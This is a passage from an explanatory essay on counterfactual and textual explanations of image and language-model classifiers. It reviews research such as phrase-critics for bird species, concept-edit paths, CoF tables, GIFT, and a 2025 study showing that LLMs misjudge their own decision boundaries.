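Defenders of local methods can reply that nobody promised reasons about whole categories. LIME has "local" in its name, and Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand, contest or change decisions about themselves. An accurate explanation of one application doesn't need to cover everyone else's. This is a good reply for the refused applicant, and it has some force for the animals too, since there may be no short general reason for a classifier's decisions. The second toy classifier, for example, has no general reason based on size alone, so an explanation that gave one would be wrong.

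That reply is less convincing when an explanation's wording suggests a general rule. The students who saw explanations of the husky classifier drew a conclusion about snow from a few photographs, and many people who studied Peeky and Stretchy looked for rules without exceptions. If a program finds that a smaller tiger would be labelled a cat and reports "not a cat, because it is large", many readers will take this to mean "too big to be a cat". The program could instead report that "a small animal with the same ears and coat would have been labelled a cat", which states only what the search found.

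With photographs, the defenders can go further and argue that the general claim is probably false. Invisible changes to the pixels can switch an image classifier's label. If such a change makes a network label an obvious tiger "cat", then the network does label something that big a cat, however well it handles ordinary pictures. A solver couldn't check the claim even if it were limited to realistic photographs, because "realistic photograph" has no precise definition, unlike "income between 0 and 50". The only available test is to try many photographs and estimate how rare the exceptions are.

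## Giving reasons in words: named attributes and language models

Testing "too big to be a cat" on photographs requires a way to connect the word "big" to the pixels the classifier receives. Several methods take their words from outside the classifier, using either descriptions written by people or a second model that has learned from such descriptions. The resulting explanations are easy to read, but it is harder to check whether they describe how the classifier decides.

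### The attribute a bird lacks

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that produces sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." Here the scarlet tanager is the foil.

The program first collects phrases typical of the foil. A model trained on people's descriptions of bird photographs generates sentences about scarlet tanagers, and the program extracts phrases such as "black wings". Another model, the checker, scores how well each phrase fits the photograph in question. The program keeps the phrase with the lowest score, negates it and adds it to a sentence about the foil.

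To train the checker, the researchers needed phrases that don't fit a photograph, but people describe what they see, not what is missing. The researchers therefore swapped attributes in the existing descriptions, assuming that a bird with a red eye doesn't also have a black one. The better of their two checkers, which Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, call a phrase-critic, finds the region of the photograph that best matches each phrase before scoring it. Its training penalizes it unless a correct description scores at least 1 point more than an altered one:

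loss = max(0, score of altered description − score of correct description + 1)

If the correct description scores 2.0 and the altered one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

The researchers found the supposedly missing attribute in people's descriptions of the same photograph 16.26 per cent of the time when the program picked a phrase at random, and 7.37 per cent of the time with the phrase-critic. The true error rate may be higher, because people don't mention everything they see. The researchers also added the missing attribute to a description of the bird, as if the bird had it. This reduced the accuracy of a separate text-based species classifier from 54.38 to 36.62 per cent, so the phrases do help to distinguish species.

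Neither test queries the image classifier. If a classifier recognized scarlet tanagers by the green leaves behind them, the program could still cite the missing black wings, because people describe the species by its black wings. Hendricks and colleagues write that their text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process" of the network, and elsewhere they call such explanations rationalizations. However, the network's internal features helped choose the foil, which was the species in the most similar photograph of a different species.

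The sentences are therefore mainly about birds, and could help someone learning to identify them. For example, a blue-winged warbler and a common yellowthroat are both yellow, and the program correctly describes the warbler as lacking a black face. But the sentence about the scarlet tanager also sounds like a category-level reason, since it implies that nothing without black wings is a scarlet tanager. If the classifier recognizes a tanager whose wings are hidden, the sentence is false as a general claim about the classifier.

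A direct test would be to edit the photograph so that the bird has black wings, then run the classifier again. Hendricks and colleagues considered such edits but found them too difficult to make in real photographs. Later methods use evidence from inside the classifier instead. For example, Vandenhende and colleagues described their swapped bird parts in words by choosing the attribute, such as crown colour, with the largest estimated effect on the decision.

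*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives an example of what can happen without this step. An earlier method explained a prediction with the word "cushions", which described a prominent part of the photograph that was irrelevant to the decision. The paper's method, TEXTER, first isolates the decisive internal features and then finds words for them. FaithTrace, from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), scores a phrase by how strongly the prediction responds when the network's internal description moves in the direction associated with that phrase. A high score is evidence about the classifier only if the method has associated the phrase with the right direction.

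### The cheapest edits to another class

*Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses only the classifier's outputs. The method starts with a collection of images, each with a list of the concepts it contains, such as "bed" or "cat". A hierarchy connects the concepts. In the paper's example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals.

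The penalty for replacing one concept with another is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Replacing a cat with a dog has a penalty of 2, because the path goes up to "mammal" and down again. Replacing a cat with an ant has a penalty of 4. The penalty for adding or removing a concept is the number of steps from it to the top of the hierarchy, which is 3 for "cat" and 1 for "animal". Users can change these penalties, for instance to discourage edits that would be impossible in practice.

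For every pair of images, the program finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one list of concepts into the other. It then calculates

cost of moving from image a to image b = cost of the edits / change in the classifier's output

A step from one image to another has a low weight if a small change in concepts accompanies a large change in the classifier's output. To explain why an image is a "bedroom" rather than a "kitchen", the program searches for the path with the lowest total weight from that image to any image the classifier labels "kitchen". The path may pass through other images.

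To get an account of a whole class, the program repeats this for many images and adds up the edits:

importance of a concept = (times added − times removed) / number of images

Replacing one concept with another counts as removing the first and adding the second. Suppose three images contain animals, and the target label is "veterinarian's office". The first already has that label. The second needs a human added and an insect replaced with a cat. The third needs a human replaced with a cat and a sofa removed. "Cat" then has an importance of 2/3, "insect" and "sofa" have −1/3 each, and "human" has 0 because it is added once and removed once.

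Filandrianos and colleagues tested this on a classifier of geometric shapes with a planted bias. One class was supposed to contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training images the cube was always grey. The three concepts with the highest importance for that class were "grey", "large grey cube" and "large grey", so the method found the bias.

It also produced surprising edits for a classifier of ordinary scenes. Those that led to "computer room" often added people but never computers or laptops. The researchers found that most of the images with this label showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories and had no computers. They concluded that the classifier relied more on people than on laptops.

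That conclusion doesn't follow from the edits alone. The program moves from one existing photograph to another instead of adding a person to the first, and the two photographs can differ in many ways that the concept lists leave out. If the lists don't include the look of a laboratory, the program may report "add people" when the classifier was responding to the room.

### Making the edits

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) turns such lists into pictures for the classifier to label. It finds an existing photograph with the desired label and similar concepts, then calculates the smallest edits that would turn the original photograph's list into that photograph's list. A diffusion model makes these edits in the original photograph one at a time, and the program queries the classifier after each edit until the label changes. The program can follow an order chosen by a vision-language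 model, which accepts pictures as well as text, or start with the edits that matter most across the whole class.

The edits provably make the smallest total change needed to turn one list of concepts into the other. Spanos and colleagues also claim that making all of them guarantees the new label. That is true of the existing photograph, but the classifier may give an edited picture with the same concepts a different label. In practice, the program sometimes ran out of edits before the label changed.

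The main experiment used driving scenes that a classifier had to label "stop" or "move". Spanos and colleagues tested conventional image networks and several of Anthropic's Claude models, which they asked to choose one of the labels. Volunteers marked the point in each sequence of edited pictures where they thought the label should change. The table gives average results for some of the classifiers.

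| Classifier | Edits before the classifier's label changed | Edits before people would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 |

In one scene, a car blocked the road. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to "move" as soon as the program removed the car, as people did. DenseNet switched only after six edits, which also removed a building and part of the pavement. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models understand scenes much as people do, and that explaining DenseNet in human terms is pointless.

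The evidence for DenseNet is fairly good in this experiment, but the general conclusion is too strong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the classifiers and also helped make the edits, deciding where to put new objects and what to paint behind those removed. The instructions also told the Claude models to pay attention to the meaning of each class. In a second experiment, on everyday scenes, the gap disappeared. When a vision-language model chose the order of the edits, ResNet18, a conventional network, changed its label after an average of about 2.5 edits, compared with 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

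Even a successful edit can mislead. Spanos and colleagues point out that a diffusion model may add a blob that looks like a bus. If the label changes, a person will think the bus mattered, but the classifier may have responded to the altered pixels without recognizing a bus.

### Counting what changes the label

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, use simpler edits and count the results. Their program divides each photograph into named segments, such as "rock" or "tree". It blurs, recolours or paints over one segment at a time and records whether the classifier's label changes to any other class. A counterfactual frequency table then shows how often altering segments with each name changed the label.

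They trained one activity classifier on photographs in which all the climbers were on natural rock. It was 99.43 per cent accurate on the training photographs but only 21.41 per cent on test photographs with different backgrounds, such as indoor climbing walls. Of the single-segment edits that changed the label "climbing", 46.2 per cent blurred rock and 11.7 per cent blurred trees. The table therefore showed the problem without the need for test photographs.

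The 46.2 per cent is rock's share of the successful edits, not the share of climbing photographs in which blurring the rock changed the label. Rock may lead the table partly because it appears in so many photographs. Another experiment shows how much the choice of percentage matters. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10 per cent of the horse photographs used to train a classifier of horses and zebras. The table shows two ways of counting the edits that changed the classifier's label.

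| Segment | Share of all images | Share of images where the program detected the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |

The watermark looks unimportant in the first column because few images have one. It ranks first in the second column, but only narrowly, and someone who hadn't planted it might have investigated the banners instead. The program also detected the watermarks only because the researchers had specified them, and a concept that nobody has named can't appear in the table.

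Removing a watermark tests whether the classifier needed it to answer "horse". Testing whether a watermark is enough for that answer would require adding one to photographs of zebras, which this experiment didn't do. The edits can also change more than intended. When the program replaced water with grass in a photograph of a boat, it also altered the passengers' faces and added text to the grass.

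### A general hypothesis and its test

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to look for a general rule in many local explanations. The method first generates counterfactual pictures that change the classifier's label, which requires access to the classifier's internals. A vision-language model then describes the difference between each original and its altered version, for example "the red thing became purple". The language model uses these descriptions and the classifier's outputs to propose rules such as "class 1 means that there is a red object".

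The program then tests the proposed rules. It first measures how closely the presence of each concept is related to the classifier's answers on ordinary images, and discards the concepts with little connection. For the rest, an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The program calculates

causal effect = |average of (answer with the concept − answer without it)|

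The answer is 1 if the classifier outputs the class in question and 0 if it doesn't. An effect of 100 per cent means that adding or removing the concept always switches the answer in the expected direction.

Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers of geometric objects, using six simple rules and two types of network. The language model proposed between two and six rules for each classifier, and for 11 of them the true rule had the largest effect. For the other, the true rule was "red metal object", but the language model had proposed only "red object" and "metal object", with effects of 43 and 12 per cent. Combining them gave the right rule, with an effect of 62 per cent.

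The description of changes was essential. When the vision-language model described each picture separately instead, the method found only 4 of the 12 rules.

Even the true rules had effects of only 24 to 72 per cent, perhaps partly because the image editor made errors. If a picture contains three metal objects, for instance, the editor has to remove all of them before the answer should change. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, and the method is better at ranking rules than at accepting or rejecting them.

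The next test involved a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. Its training data had a planted bias in which every image with a vehicle on the left was labelled "cannot turn right". The language model proposed 13 concepts, and 3 of them passed the first test. Their causal effects were 51 per cent for dense traffic, 45 per cent for dense traffic in the left lane and 27 per cent for dense traffic close to the car. Zablocki and colleagues set no threshold for the causal effect, so 3 out of 13 is the closest available measure of how many proposed concepts held up. Dense traffic may have ranked above the planted bias only because it usually fills the left lane too. In an earlier study, 35 per cent of people who looked at counterfactual images for this classifier missed the bias.

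The results were weaker for a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young". Glasses had the largest effect of any single concept, at 10.5 per cent. Changing glasses together with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes raised the effect to 26.8 per cent. No short phrase seems to account for most of this classifier's decisions.

A causal effect is also an average, so it can't establish a category-level reason. In the table of eight animals, none of the four large kinds is a cat and two of the four small kinds are. Size therefore has an effect of 50 percentage points on the answer "cat". A different classifier could label three of the four small kinds and one of the four large kinds "cat". The effect would still be 50 percentage points (3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2), but "too big to be a cat" would be false.

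### Classifiers that explain themselves

A large language model can also act as the classifier and then explain its own prediction. If it predicts that a patient has a high risk of heart disease, a doctor can ask what would have changed the prediction to low risk. It might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. The doctor doesn't need a surrogate, a search or a separate vocabulary, but the answer is useful only if the model would predict a low risk for the same patient with a blood pressure of 110.

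In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. The models had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used only two to four features, with fewer than 2,000 possible combinations, so the researchers could submit them all and map each model's full decision boundary.

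They then asked each model to change each input so that the model would give the opposite answer. They submitted the altered input in a new conversation, because the earlier answer might otherwise influence the model. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's answer, and minimal if no input closer to the original would also have changed the answer.

The researchers measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results, so the distance between opposite extremes is 1. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 5,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors costs less than $1.5 million, but its prediction would change at 6,000 square feet. That change has a distance of about 0.03. If the model instead gives the largest house in the data as its counterfactual, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms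 and four floors, the distance is about 0.59. This counterfactual is valid, but its distance is about 0.56 greater than necessary.

The models often did almost this. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it suggested the largest possible house 46 per cent of the time. Its counterfactuals were valid every time on the three tasks, but they revealed little about where its decision boundary lay.

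When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97.1 to 36.3 per cent, and o3's share fell to around 40 per cent. The table shows how far o3's valid counterfactuals exceeded the smallest change, and how often o3 found the smallest change.

| Task | Excess distance, any change | Excess distance, smallest change requested | Exact, any change | Exact, smallest change requested |
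|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

Across all models and tasks, the share of exact answers rose from 2.9 to 14.9 per cent, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task. A doctor who asked for the smallest change would therefore usually get a false statement about the model.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The models trained to reason at length could compare distances almost perfectly. Llama's decision boundary was also fairly stable. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91.4 per cent of Llama's invalid counterfactuals failed with every wording.

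Another possible cause appears in the written reasoning of one of the DeepSeek models. In 30 samples, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered input, and it often wrote as if it were explaining some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid counterfactuals on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training does not reward a model for learning how it would behave in a separate conversation.

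All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But more capable models did not do clearly better in this test, and real tasks with more features would probably be harder. The failures are also specific to counterfactuals, so a model that can't locate its decision boundary might still correctly report that blood pressure mattered.

### Testing "too big to be a cat"

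The same kind of test can show whether the reason a language model gives for classifying an animal affected its answer. Suppose a model reads that an animal is 60 centimetres tall, with pointed ears and a plain coat. It answers "dog" and explains that the animal is too big to be a cat.

The tester resubmits the description in new conversations, changing only the height. She repeats each version several times, because answers may vary. She also changes a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the day of the week, to see how often the answer changes anyway. If the model answers "cat" at 35 centimetres and below, size mattered to its answer about this animal. She can also ask the model for the greatest height at which it would have answered "cat". A reply of 30 would be valid but not minimal, while a reply of 45 would be false.

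If the model answers "dog" at every height, its reason fails for this animal in the counterfactual sense, because a smaller height would not have changed the answer to "cat". The general claim could still be true, as it was for the large dog with floppy ears in the table of eight animals.

The tester can check the general claim by taking animals the model already labels "cat" and raising only their height, to 60 centimetres or more. If the model still labels even one of them "cat", the claim is false. Otherwise the test supports the claim but, as with any black box, doesn't prove it.

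With photographs, she would also need an image editor that makes the animal look bigger rather than closer, and someone would have to check that the ears, coat and face stayed the same.

The test matters most when the stated reason is true of the animal. A vision-language model might recognize a Great Dane by its face, answer "dog" and then give its size as the reason because Great Danes are known to be big. If it would still answer "dog" for a cat-sized Great Dane and "cat" for an enormous cat, size played no part in its decision.
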